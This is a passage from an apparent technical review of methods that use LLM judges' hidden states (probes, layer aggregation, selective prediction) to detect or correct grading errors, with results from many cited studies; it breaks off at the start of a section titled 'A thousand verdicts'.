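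Gulati and Wunder prove a formula that turns an AUROC into something more practical. If a reviewer checks the verdicts with the highest error scores first, then

average share of errors found = e/2 + (1 − e) × AUROC

Here e is the error rate, and the average runs over every amount of checking, from none of the verdicts to all of them. For a judge that is wrong a third of the time, the probe's AUROC of 0.616 gives 58%, stated confidence's AUROC of 0.604 gives 57%, and checking at random gives 50%. So on hard cases unlike its training data, the probe of Radharapu and colleagues produced much better probabilities than the judge's stated confidence but was hardly better at finding mistakes.

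### Hedging in the text

The prompt told the judge to express its uncertainty, so the probe may partly be picking up doubts that anyone could read in the text. Radharapu and colleagues intend this, which is sensible if the goal is a good error score. But we can't tell from their results how much of the score comes from information that isn't in the text.

A judge's written reasoning alone can predict its verdict errors well. Qi and colleagues use no hidden states. Their method splits a fact-checking judge's reasoning into separate checks, then measures whether the checks agree with the verdict, how clearly the reasoning decides each claim one way or the other, and how well the evidence supports the reasoning. A logistic regression combines the three measures. It had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.91 for GPT-4.1-mini on three public benchmarks, and 0.56 to 0.70 for the Qwen3.5 judges whose token probabilities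 tended to be higher for wrong verdicts. These benchmarks differ from JudgeBench, so the results don't show that reading the text works better than a probe. A fair test would give a text classifier the same reasoning and measure how much adding the hidden state improves its predictions.

Gulati and Wunder avoid the problem by having the judge give its verdict straight after the prompt. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each solved problems from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics), then judged whether their own solutions were correct. Because the judge wrote nothing before the verdict, a probe could not pick up any hedging by the judge, and the probability of the verdict token was most useful.

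The probe is more elaborate than a linear one. It reads the outputs of attention heads, the parts of each layer that draw information from earlier positions. It uses the 32 heads that best separate right from wrong solutions in the training data, feeds their outputs to five small neural networks, and averages the results.

The probe had a higher AUROC than p(YES) in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen on GSM8K, where the probe scored 0.858 and p(YES) scored 0.873, a difference that could be due to chance. When a reviewer could check only 5% of the solutions in that combination, the probe still found 40.2% of the errors, compared with 30.8% for p(YES). AUROC gives equal weight to every amount of checking, so it can miss an advantage among the solutions ranked most likely to have a wrong verdict.

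The largest gain came with Gemma on GSM8K, where 80 of 1,319 solutions were wrong. A reviewer who checked 5% of the solutions (66) would find 39 of the wrong ones using the probe's ranking and 21 using p(YES). A random sample of the same size would contain about four. Across all six combinations, the gain ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points.

Some of the gains are small because the number of solutions checked limits how many errors can be found. Llama got almost half of the MATH problems wrong, so checking 5% of its solutions could find at most about 10% of the errors. The probe reached that limit because nearly every solution it flagged was wrong, compared with about 79% of those flagged by p(YES).

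The labels in this experiment mark whether the solution is correct, not whether the judge's verdict is correct. Campos and colleagues found that verdict errors are harder to predict than solution correctness. Gulati and Wunder's results are therefore good evidence that a hidden state can contain information that the verdict token's probability doesn't, but they don't measure how well a probe detects verdict errors.

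### Predicting position flips

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, train probes to predict whether a judge will change its choice when the order of the two answers is swapped. Detecting these flips normally requires running the judge twice on every pair. If a probe could identify the risky pairs after one run, a user would need to rerun only those.

They gave 620 JudgeBench pairs to three Qwen3 judges and Llama-3.1-8B and kept the 534 on which every judge gave a usable verdict with the answers in both orders. Each judge wrote brief reasoning, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a one-token verdict. The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state just before the verdict token, at one of four depths in the model. It uses only the run in the original order. The label is 1 if the judge's choice changed when the answers were swapped and 0 if it didn't. They kept variants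 of the same question in the same part of the data so that the probe couldn't score well by memorising questions.

The baseline was another logistic regression, trained on six features that don't require hidden states: stated confidence, the signed and absolute gaps between the two verdict tokens' scores, the signed and absolute differences in length between the answers, and which answer the judge chose.

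| Judge | Pairs that flipped | AUROC, six features | AUROC, probe | AUROC, probe on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.734 |

The probe beat the six features by 0.062 to 0.113, a margin too large to be explained by chance for any judge. However, a probe could score well just by detecting which answer the judge is about to choose, which the hidden state just before the verdict nearly reveals. If a judge favours the answer shown first, its choices of that answer will flip more often. Shaik and colleagues therefore also compared flips only with non-flips in which the judge had made the same choice. Both methods did worse, but the probe's lead grew to between 0.108 and 0.126.

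For the last column, they trained the probes on all 534 JudgeBench pairs and applied them unchanged to 1,802 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. The AUROCs were 0.685 to 0.853. Flips were rarer on MT-Bench for every judge, at 17% to 38%, so the probes' ranking remained useful even though the base rate had changed. This is better evidence of transfer than a low ECE on a benchmark where the judge is right about as often as on the training data.

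Repeated sampling is no substitute for swapping the answers, because a judge can repeat its verdict in one order and change it in the other. In a control experiment, Shaik and colleagues reran 100 pairs in the original order, with each judge always choosing its most likely next token. No verdict changed, but swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge.

However, a flip is only a proxy for an error. The original verdict was right on 47% to 51% of the pairs that flipped, and on only 60% to 69% of the stable pairs.

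Suppose that 400 of 1,000 pairs flip, that half of the original verdicts on those pairs are wrong, and that 35% of the verdicts on the 600 stable pairs are wrong. The flipping pairs then contain 200 errors and the stable pairs contain 210. A probe that predicted every flip perfectly would have an AUROC of only about 0.57 as a predictor of errors. The Qwen3-8B probe's AUROC of 0.850 for predicting flips therefore doesn't mean that it can find wrong verdicts equally well. It does suggest that the probe could save second runs, although Shaik and colleagues did not measure the saving.

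### Replacing the verdict

Other researchers use the grader's hidden states to replace its original grade with a better one. With an error score, the original verdict stays and a reviewer can use the score to decide whether to check it. A replacement grade doesn't require a reviewer, but it will be wrong in some cases too, and it doesn't necessarily come with an estimate of when.

Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, introduce a replacement method called LAGER for judges that score one answer at a time. They had noticed that scores read from some middle or upper layers agreed better with human ratings than scores from the final layer. At the position where the judge is about to write its score, LAGER takes the hidden state from every layer and applies the model's final output step to each. This produces a number for each possible score at each layer. LAGER combines the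 layers with one weight per layer, converts the totals to probabilities and takes the average score:

s* = Σ s · P(s)

If the probabilities of 3, 4 and 5 are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the ordinary score is 4 and the probability-weighted average is 4.3. Two answers with the same ordinary score can therefore have different averages. A model with 32 layers has only 33 weights to fit, including one for the vectors that enter the first layer. Lai and colleagues fit the weights once per model on a small set of human scores, then use them on every benchmark.

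For Llama 3.1 8B, the average rank correlation with human scores over three benchmarks rose from 0.33 to 0.49 when the judge gave its score directly. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, the correlation rose only from 0.45 to 0.48. This fits Xu's finding on token probabilities: once the reasoning has determined the score, there is less information left to recover at the score token.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* tests three replacements, which it calls latent judges. One is the average score weighted by the final layer's probabilities, another is the probability of "yes" when the prompt asks whether an answer is good, and the third is a probe that predicts quality from the hidden state. Much of their appeal is that they break ties. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the answer GPT-4 judged better a strictly higher score in 50.1% of pairs and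 an equal or higher score in 92.6%, so about 42% of pairs were ties.

The average score and the probability of "yes" picked the better answer at least as often as ordinary scores from 1 to 10, and up to 5 percentage points more often. But the probability of "yes" did worse at matching human or GPT-4 ratings of single answers, because it was nearly always close to 0 or 1. Probes were most useful for models with poorly calibrated token probabilities. One of these was Prometheus, a model specially trained as a judge, which didn't follow the new prompts at all.

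Maiya and colleagues replace the verdict in pairwise comparisons. They run the model on two versions of the same prompt, one ending with the statement that the better text is Choice 1 and the other that it is Choice 2. Both versions contain the same two texts, so subtracting one final hidden state from the other cancels most of what the prompts share. Before subtracting, they remove the average difference between prompts that end in "1" and prompts that end in "2". They then fit

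P(Choice 1 is better) = sigmoid(w · (h₁ − h₂))

where h₁ and h₂ are the two adjusted hidden states. They also have a version that needs no human labels. It uses the direction along which the differences h₁ − h₂ vary most, on the theory that this reflects which statement the model itself finds more plausible.

Across six datasets and four model families, the version without labels beat ordinary prompting in every case except with the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Labels improved the results further. With 5,000 labels, the probes also did better than fine-tuning the Gemma 2 models on the same examples.

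For Llama 3.1 70B, Maiya and colleagues trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the other five. Probes trained without labels had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.70 to 0.99, compared with 0.58 to 0.99 for probes trained with labels. Training with labels apparently made the probes more specific to their training dataset. Maiya and colleagues also warn that changing the persona in the prompt, such as by telling the model it is a smart professor, can significantly affect such probes.

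In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in replacing the verdict by grading with the hidden states of small models that are poor at writing out judgments. If an internal score is more accurate than the verdict, the model may hold information that its verdict leaves out. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) investigate this possibility in *Opening LLM Judges*.

With only two possible verdicts, flagging and replacing are closely related. If the judge chose answer A and a replacement probe gives a 0.3 probability that A is better, the estimated chance of an error is 0.7. If that estimate is well calibrated, it makes sense to switch to B, which lowers the chance of error to 0.3. After all such switches, no verdict has an estimated error chance above 0.5, and the cases closest to 0.5 most need human review. Switching verdicts is safe only if the probabilities are right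 for the cases at hand. A user who trusts only the probe's ranking of cases would do better to leave the verdicts alone and send the highest-scoring ones for review.

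## Whether the grader knows more than it says

The argument for reading a grader's hidden states has four premises:

1. The grader sometimes gives a wrong verdict.
2. Its hidden states then still contain information that points to the right one.
3. A probe can extract that information.
4. No cheaper signal, such as the verdict's probability or the text of the answers, carries the same information.

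Graders make mistakes, but their hidden states may not contain information that helps predict when. If they do, a probe may fail to pick it out, or it may be just as easy to get from the text.

One way to look for the information without a probe is to rephrase the question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear with rephrasing from errors that recur under every phrasing. If rephrasing produces the right answer, the model already had access to the relevant knowledge, since its weights didn't change and the new wording added no information. In a similar test, Xu's fact-checking judges often identified conflicting evidence that their verdicts had ignored.

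A probe can test this more directly. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained one only on trials where a model had picked the wrong value from about 50 candidates. In one condition, the probe found the correct value 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. This result shows that a model can output a wrong answer while its last layer still encodes the right one, although the task wasn't grading.

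### Fifty judges that did worse than chance

*Opening LLM Judges*, by Mukherjee and Sitaram, reports the broadest test on graders. They ran 64 open-weight evaluators, with 0.36 to 405 billion parameters, on 14 datasets. The main experiment used 50 judges that pick the better of two answers. The other 14 evaluators are nine reward models and five very large judges.

The main experiment uses answer pairs from the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the answer that looks better on the surface is the worse one. Each judge graded every pair in both orders, and Mukherjee and Sitaram averaged the two results. The judges agreed with the human label on 45.6% of pairs, although their median accuracy on LLMBar's easy part was 89%. A probe on their hidden states agreed with the human label on 84.6% of pairs. A smaller probe, which uses only one number per layer, agreed on 75.8%. That number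 is the verdict the judge would give if the layer fed straight into the output step.

The probe may have learned to prefer short answers, since always picking the shorter answer gets 79.9% on these pairs. To test this, Mukherjee and Sitaram used regression to remove nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, from the hidden states. A probe trained on what remained got 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for one trained on shuffled labels. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, a probe got 68.4%, compared with 48.2% for the judges' verdicts.

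The probe kept about half of its lead over guessing after a linear regression to remove surface features. This is decent evidence that the hidden states held information about quality that the verdicts didn't reflect. It isn't conclusive, because the regression covered only the measured features and could have missed traces of those.

### Where the gain appears

LLMBar is an extreme case, and the gain varied a lot across the eight benchmarks of paired answers. In the table, "length only" is the accuracy of a classifier given only the lengths of the two answers.

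| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict, both orders averaged | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.684 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.456 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.815 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.697 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.616 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.545 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.608 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.582 | 0.555 |

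On JudgeBench the probe added almost nothing, and on HH-RLHF it did slightly worse than the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram propose length-only accuracy as a diagnostic that users can compute before fitting a probe. Its rank correlation with the probe's gain was 0.90, using the smaller probe and verdicts from a single order. Only about 0.5% of the possible orderings of eight benchmarks would give a correlation that strong by chance. The diagnostic from one run also predicted the gains in a second run, with a correlation of 0.95. As a rule of thumb, they suggest reading hidden states when length-only accuracy is 75% or more. Only three benchmarks are above that threshold, and they advise rechecking it in new settings.

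The diagnostic implies that a probe helps most where length, which takes almost no compute to measure, already predicts the human label well. On RewardBench 2, the length classifier beats the probe by five points. Mukherjee and Sitaram reply that the length classifier needs labels from the benchmark it scores and drops to chance where length carries no signal. But the probe needs the same labels, and on JudgeBench it does no better than the verdict. Their stronger evidence is the probe's 68.6% on LLMBar after they removed length, which no length-based classifier could achieve.

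They also tested two datasets of Indian-language answers in which people scored one answer at a time against a rubric. With no second answer to compare, a judge can't favor the longer answer or the one in a particular position, so they predicted no gain from the hidden states, and they found none. On Samiksha, the rank correlation with human scores was −0.006 for the judges' own scores and 0.017 for the probe. On Pariksha, it was 0.013 and −0.053.

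This confirms the prediction only weakly, because all four correlations are practically zero. The judges may have had no relevant information, or 80 human scores per dataset may be too few to detect it. Lai and colleagues combined layers for judges that score single answers. Those judges' scores already correlated with people's, and combining layers raised the correlation. Mukherjee and Sitaram reconcile the two results by suggesting that hidden states help whenever the error enters at the output stage, as with a bias towards long answers or badly calibrated score tokens. This is plausible, but the length diagnostic can detect only the length bias in advance.

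### What abstention added

Mukherjee and Sitaram also let the system skip the cases it was least sure of. They averaged its accuracy on the remaining cases as they varied the share kept from almost none to all. On LLMBar, the average was 0.822 with the probe's confidence and 0.431 with the verdict margin, the judge's own preference for one answer over the other. On RewardBench 2, the figures were 0.921 and 0.744. The verdict margin did better on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, by 0.013 and 0.030.

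Most of the 0.391 gain on LLMBar comes from using the probe's answers in place of the judge's verdicts, not from using its confidence to flag errors. Before any skipping, the smaller probe is right on 75.8% of pairs and the order-averaged verdict on 45.6%, which accounts for 30 of the 39 points. Skipping then raises the probe's accuracy by about 6 points and lowers the verdict's by 2 or 3. On JudgeBench, skipping adds about 1.5 points when based on the probe's confidence and 2.2 when based on the verdict margin. Someone who wants to keep the judge's verdicts and only needs to know which to distrust should expect a much smaller gain than 0.391.

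### Decodable, influential, used

That a probe can read the right answer from hidden states doesn't show that the judge "knew" it. Mukherjee and Sitaram avoid that word and distinguish three claims:

- **Decodable:** a classifier can predict the human label from the hidden states.
- **Causally influential:** changing the hidden states changes the verdict.
- **Used:** the judge relied on the decodable information when it reached its verdict.

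The probe results show only that the preference can be decoded. To test whether it influences the verdict, they edited the hidden states of 41 judges mid-run. In one kind of edit, called patching, they ran a judge on the same pair with the answers swapped, copied the hidden state from one layer, and inserted it into the original run. In the typical judge, this first flipped the verdict on most pairs 58% of the way through the layers. Applying the output step to each layer didn't reveal the final verdict until 91% of the way through. These depths are rough because they tested each judge at ten depths on 8 to 12 pairs, but in 34 of 39 judges, patching flipped the verdict at an earlier layer than the one where the output step revealed it.

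Other edits showed where the biases were located in the judges. Switching off a few attention heads reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Removing the direction that encodes length eliminated the preference for longer answers but did not change agreement with human labels. Removing the misleading cue was apparently not enough to make the judges use the better information that a probe could find.

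None of this shows that a judge used the information. For instance, a judge's hidden states may reveal which language an answer is in even if the verdict doesn't depend on it. A probe trained on many labels can also combine features of the text into an assessment that the judge never makes. This hardly matters for flagging errors, because a reviewer can act on a correct flag either way. But the claim that the judge had the right answer and gave a different one remains unproven.

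Probes on hidden states can beat trained evaluators even without a judge's verdict to start from. *JudgeBreak* fitted probes to Qwen3-32B in 95 settings, including creative writing, summarisation and safety. The probes picked the better text 78.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or GPT-5.4 judge. On creative writing labelled by experts, probes scored 96% and reward models 11% to 15%. Reversing the reward models' choices would make them right at least 85% of the time, so they also contain a lot of information about expert taste. But a user would need labels to know that the choices should be reversed, and the probes were fitted with such labels. Where annotators disagreed about quality, every method stayed near chance.

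### What a high AUROC can mean

If a probe predicts the grader's errors with an AUROC of 0.80, it may be detecting the individual mistakes. It may instead be detecting surface cues, such as length, that correlate with mistakes. Or it may be detecting hard questions, on which mistakes are common, without distinguishing the answers the grader misjudged from those it graded correctly.

Problem difficulty alone can help a probe predict a grader's errors. For example, if a grader judges five answers to an easy problem and five to a hard one, the probe could do this by detecting only which problem each answer is for.

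| Problem | Error score of all five verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |
| Hard | 0.9 | 4 | 1 |

There are 25 ways to pair a wrong verdict with a right one. In 16 of them, the wrong verdict has the higher score because it is on the hard problem and the right one is on the easy problem. In one pair, the problems are reversed and the right verdict has the higher score. The other eight pairs are on the same problem and are all ties, which count as half. The pooled AUROC is therefore (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80, even though the AUROC within each problem is 0.5.

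Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × (within-problem AUROC) + (1 − λ) × (between-problem AUROC)

Here λ is the share of wrong-right pairs that come from the same problem. In the example, λ is 8/25, the within-problem AUROC is 0.5 and the between-problem AUROC is 16/17. λ shrinks as problems are added. With 50 easy and 50 hard problems of this kind, it would be below 1%, and the between-problem AUROC would almost entirely determine the pooled AUROC. If each problem appears only once, as in many benchmarks, λ is zero and the within-problem AUROC is undefined.

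The same pattern appears in real datasets. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) measured how well the gap between a model's top token scores predicts whether its reasoning ends in a right answer. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the 0.801 for pairs from different questions, because those made up 99% of all pairs. For pairs from the same question, the AUROC was 0.583.

Bulut reproduced a published result in which a probe predicts success from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning. Across 256 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496. Bulut also scored 192,315 answers from DeepSeek-R1 by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This score uses neither the question nor the answer, but its AUROC was 0.873, inside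 the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that papers report for probes.

A question's difficulty is also easy to predict from hidden states. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained linear probes on a model's activations from before it starts its answer. How hard people find a question was easier to predict from these activations than how likely the model was to succeed. With more reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b solved more problems, but the correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40.

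Recognising hard questions can help a person choose which verdicts to check. In the example, checking all five verdicts on the hard problem finds four of the five errors after half the work. But it doesn't help a grader rank several answers to the same prompt, which graders often have to do when they supply training rewards. It is also weak evidence that the grader's hidden states contain the correction to a wrong verdict.

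### Signals that survive the control

The internal state still carries some information about which answers to the same question are right. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) drew ten answers to each question and compared the right ones with the wrong ones. On TriviaQA, the probe's AUROC was 0.948 overall and 0.743 within questions. But counting how often the model gave each answer worked about as well. Over all the datasets, the within-question AUROC with one model was 0.650 for the probe and 0.637 for counting. With the other model, it was 0.637 for the probe and 0.669 for counting.

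*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that a probe scored the right answer above the wrong one in about 74% of same-question pairs, before either answer had stated its conclusion. (A looped model runs the same layers several times.) The probe's accuracy seems to depend on which answer reaches its conclusion first. It ranked 76% of pairs correctly when the wrong answer did so, and 52% of the others. DeBERTa, a small language model that read only the text, did equally well on one of the two datasets.

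Researchers can also build the control into the probe's training. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) subtracts the average hidden state for each problem before fitting the probe, which removes whatever all attempts at a problem share, including its difficulty.

For graders, the most relevant test of this kind is *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*. It used five open-weight models as code reviewers and trained a probe for each on pairs of Python functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw fixed. The two functions in a pair do nearly the same job, so a probe can't tell them apart by difficulty. On real vulnerabilities of a type they hadn't seen in training, the probes scored the flawed function as more suspicious in 61% to 67% of pairs, which beat the reviewers' own yes-or-no probabilities under every prompt tried. When asked for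 a written verdict, even with reasoning, the reviewers usually gave the same answer for both functions.

This is good evidence, with difficulty held fixed, that hidden states can contain information missing from the verdict. The signal is modest, though, since guessing would be right 50% of the time. Fixes may share surface features, such as an extra input check, that a text classifier could also learn.

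### Cheaper signals and outside observers

Most papers compare a probe with one output signal at a time, which is easy for the probe to outperform. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first combined all the signals they could get without hidden states: the answer, its length and format, its full text, token scores and agreement between samples, and the prompt. They then added a hidden-state probe and measured the gain in AUROC.

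Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. When the models had to recall the identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, the probe raised AUROC by 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. On multiple-choice questions it added 0.029 and 0.060, though Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the comparison also included its full response. The recall task left little room for improvement because the identifier alone predicted Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.983. A probe tested alone would score very well on that task and still add almost nothing for someone who already had the text. The study predicted errors in models' answers, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison on graders' verdicts.

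Another test is to check whether a different model's hidden states predict a model's errors as well as its own do. If so, the signal comes from the question rather than from anything private to the model that made the errors. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on three models' hidden states at the end of a question, before any answer. For mathematics, another model's hidden states predicted a model's success about as well as its own did. For factual questions, the same was true of two of the three models.

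One reason is that the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Both were right or both were wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but still none on mathematical ones. This suggests that a model's states carry some private information about whether it can recall a fact. But a user would gain less on a normal mix of questions, because this selection favours the model's own states. When exactly one model is right, any sign in the other model's states of how that other model will do predicts the opposite of the correct result.

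Probes on graders have a related ambiguity. Gulati and Wunder point out that a grader's judgment of a solution is usually correct, so a probe trained on correctness labels may learn to detect the grader's judgment instead of correctness. When the grader is confident and wrong, such a probe would repeat the mistake.

### The confidently wrong grader

Hidden states seem to separate a model that is guessing from one that is recalling something, but they are much worse at separating true recall from false. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete factual sentences and split the errors into two kinds. In the first, the model has no information about an obscure person and makes up a birthplace. In the second, the model has a strong but misleading association, so it may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of"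 with "Chicago". To tell the two kinds apart, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the output changed. A large change meant that the error depended on an association.

| Signal, LLaMA-3-8B | AUROC, errors without an association | AUROC, errors from an association |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

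For errors based on an association, the probe was clearly better than the answer's probability, which was no better than chance. But its AUROC of 0.69 is far below the 0.93 that the same kind of probe achieved on made-up answers. The split exaggerates this contrast somewhat, since it selects association errors for resembling correct recall. Association errors were 16% of all errors for LLaMA but about 29% of errors on the most popular third of subjects, so an average AUROC over a test set full of obscure names would hide the problem.

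By contrast, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that, on questions about financial reports, the probe was most valuable among confident answers, where output signals provide little information. The probe's advantage was largest for sign errors and for calculation errors, in which the model found all the right figures but computed the wrong result. It had no consistent advantage on scale errors.

The kind of mistake may explain the difference. A model that makes an arithmetic slip has the correct inputs in its context, so its hidden states may reflect the mismatch, while a model that links Obama's birth to Chicago has no information that contradicts the link. If that is right, probes should be better at catching slips than misconceptions, though neither paper tests this directly.

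How a probe is trained also affects which errors it misses. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) sampled many continuations from points along wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems. They used these to distinguish near misses, where a continuation could still have succeeded, from solutions that one step had made practically unrecoverable. A probe on Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter model rated 81% of the unrecoverable solutions and 47% of the near misses as more likely right than wrong. A second probe, trained differently on the same hidden states, scored the unrecoverable solutions lower than the near misses. The first probe's overall AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.77 for a classifier using eleven features of the text.

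### Asking another model

A second grader won't catch a confident error if it shares the misconception behind it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that match its own. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a judge of a different type, even when set to high effort.

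Judges trained separately still make correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed used for training, and a mean correlation of 0.24 between different models.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 judges disagreed with the human label on 38 items in one dataset, 8 in a second and 4 in a third. If their errors were independent, the expected number of such items would be below one. Some of these items may be very hard, which would produce the same clustering of errors even if the judges had no shared misconception.

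### A judge that praised the bug

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, directly observed a shared misconception. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs for a small coding task in batches of eight. An evaluator scored each batch, and the best two programs seeded the next, for twelve rounds. Half of the score came from tests visible during the search, and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, in a standard configuration from the evaluation framework DeepEval. Hidden tests, which were not used for selection, measured whether the programs were correct.

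One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. The winning program also merged intervals that don't touch, turning (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4). Opus quoted the faulty line, accurately described what it did, praised that behavior, and gave the program a perfect score. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

Gozel then asked the judges to solve the task themselves, three times each. Opus succeeded once, and its two failed attempts contained versions of the same mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, succeeded all three times. With Haiku as the judge, only 4 of 96 programs scored well while failing the hidden tests. The samples are small, but they show that a more capable model can be the worse judge on a particular task.

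Gozel tested a remedy called commit-first judging, in which the judge solves the task before it sees any candidate and then accepts only candidates that match its own solution. In an earlier study that Gozel cites, this cut the rate at which a judge accepted wrong answers to 1.2%, from 71.9% when the judge reasoned step by step with the candidate in view. Gozel also checked default configurations in eight evaluation frameworks and found that none of the 24 to which the method could apply used it.

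With commit-first judging on the interval task, 0 of 96 programs fooled the evaluator in both runs, and Opus's recorded solution was correct this time. On a second task, reading durations such as hours and minutes from text, commit-first judging increased the number of high-scoring faulty programs from 37 and 41 in the two standard runs to 50 and 75. Opus's solution accepted badly formed durations and passed only two-thirds of the hidden checks. In one run, the programs settled at the same two-thirds while the evaluator scored them at 0.99. In the other, they recovered to 96%. Neither judge had solved this task in any of its three attempts.

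Gozel's judges are closed models, so the experiment has no hidden states to examine, but it does show the difficulty a probe would face. Opus noticed the faulty line and described it in its explanation, but misread the task. Its one success in three suggests that it could sometimes read the task correctly, so asking it to solve the task several times might have exposed the error. On the duration task, there was no sign of a correct reading to recover. A probe could still learn to flag such programs if its training labels included the same mistake, but the knowledge would then come from whoever wrote the labels.

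Gozel's check is cheap enough to run before anyone collects labels for a probe. Covering all four tasks in the study took twelve calls per judge and cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for Haiku. The check needs tests that the judge hasn't seen, so it works for code and mathematics but not for matters of taste.

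## Withholding uncertain verdicts

The simplest way to use an error score is to pick a cut-off, t. The system accepts a verdict if its error score is at most t and withholds it otherwise. Statisticians call this selective prediction, or classification with a reject option. Two numbers describe the result:

acceptance rate = accepted verdicts / all verdicts

selective risk = wrong accepted verdicts / accepted verdicts

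Papers usually call the acceptance rate "coverage". Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, apply these definitions to LLM judges that decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct. They write the selective risk as R(t) = E[W | U ≤ t], where U is the judge's uncertainty and W is 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right.

Lowering t withholds more verdicts, and if the score predicts errors, the error rate among the rest falls. Plotting selective risk against acceptance rate for every t gives the risk-coverage curve. A score that doesn't predict errors gives a flat line at the grader's overall error rate, because it withholds the same fraction of right verdicts as wrong ones.

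### From character recognition to neural networks

The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on machines that read characters. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes the optimal rejection rule and how its error rate relates to its rejection rate. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states the rule, which rejects a case if the probability of its most likely class is below a threshold. The threshold depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection.

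Suppose a wrong verdict causes a loss C and a withheld verdict causes a loss K. Accepting a verdict that has a probability p of being wrong causes an average loss of pC, so withholding it is better whenever p is above K/C. If an error is ten times as bad as a withheld verdict, the system should withhold every verdict with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

Chow assumed that the probabilities were known. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied systems that have to learn from examples, and assumed that one of the candidate rules classifies every case correctly. Their strategy keeps every candidate rule that fits the training examples and accepts a new case only if all of those rules agree on it. The accepted cases then contain no errors, because the correct rule is among those that agree. But the system may have to withhold many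 verdicts. For linear classifiers, any strategy that guarantees zero errors must withhold every verdict on some distributions of cases. Graders don't meet the assumption that one rule is always correct, because no rule can match every label when experts label the same text differently.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used the top-class probability from already trained image classifiers as a confidence score. They chose a target error rate and used labelled images to find a cut-off that met it. They preferred this to setting costs, which they thought would be hard to state for decisions such as disengaging an autopilot. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, their classifier was wrong about 6.5% of the time. With a target of 2%, it accepted 85% of the test images and was wrong on 1.5% of those. With a target of 1%, it accepted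 79% and was wrong on 0.9%.

They also compared two confidence scores on ImageNet, a harder set of images. When the system accepted 60% of the images, the error rate was 10% with one score and more than 20% with the other.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that the best strategy is to accept the cases with the lowest chance of error, up to some cut-off, whether the goal is to minimise cost, maximise the acceptance rate for a target risk, or minimise the risk for a target acceptance rate. To support this strategy, a score only has to put the cases in the right order.

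### A thousand verdicts

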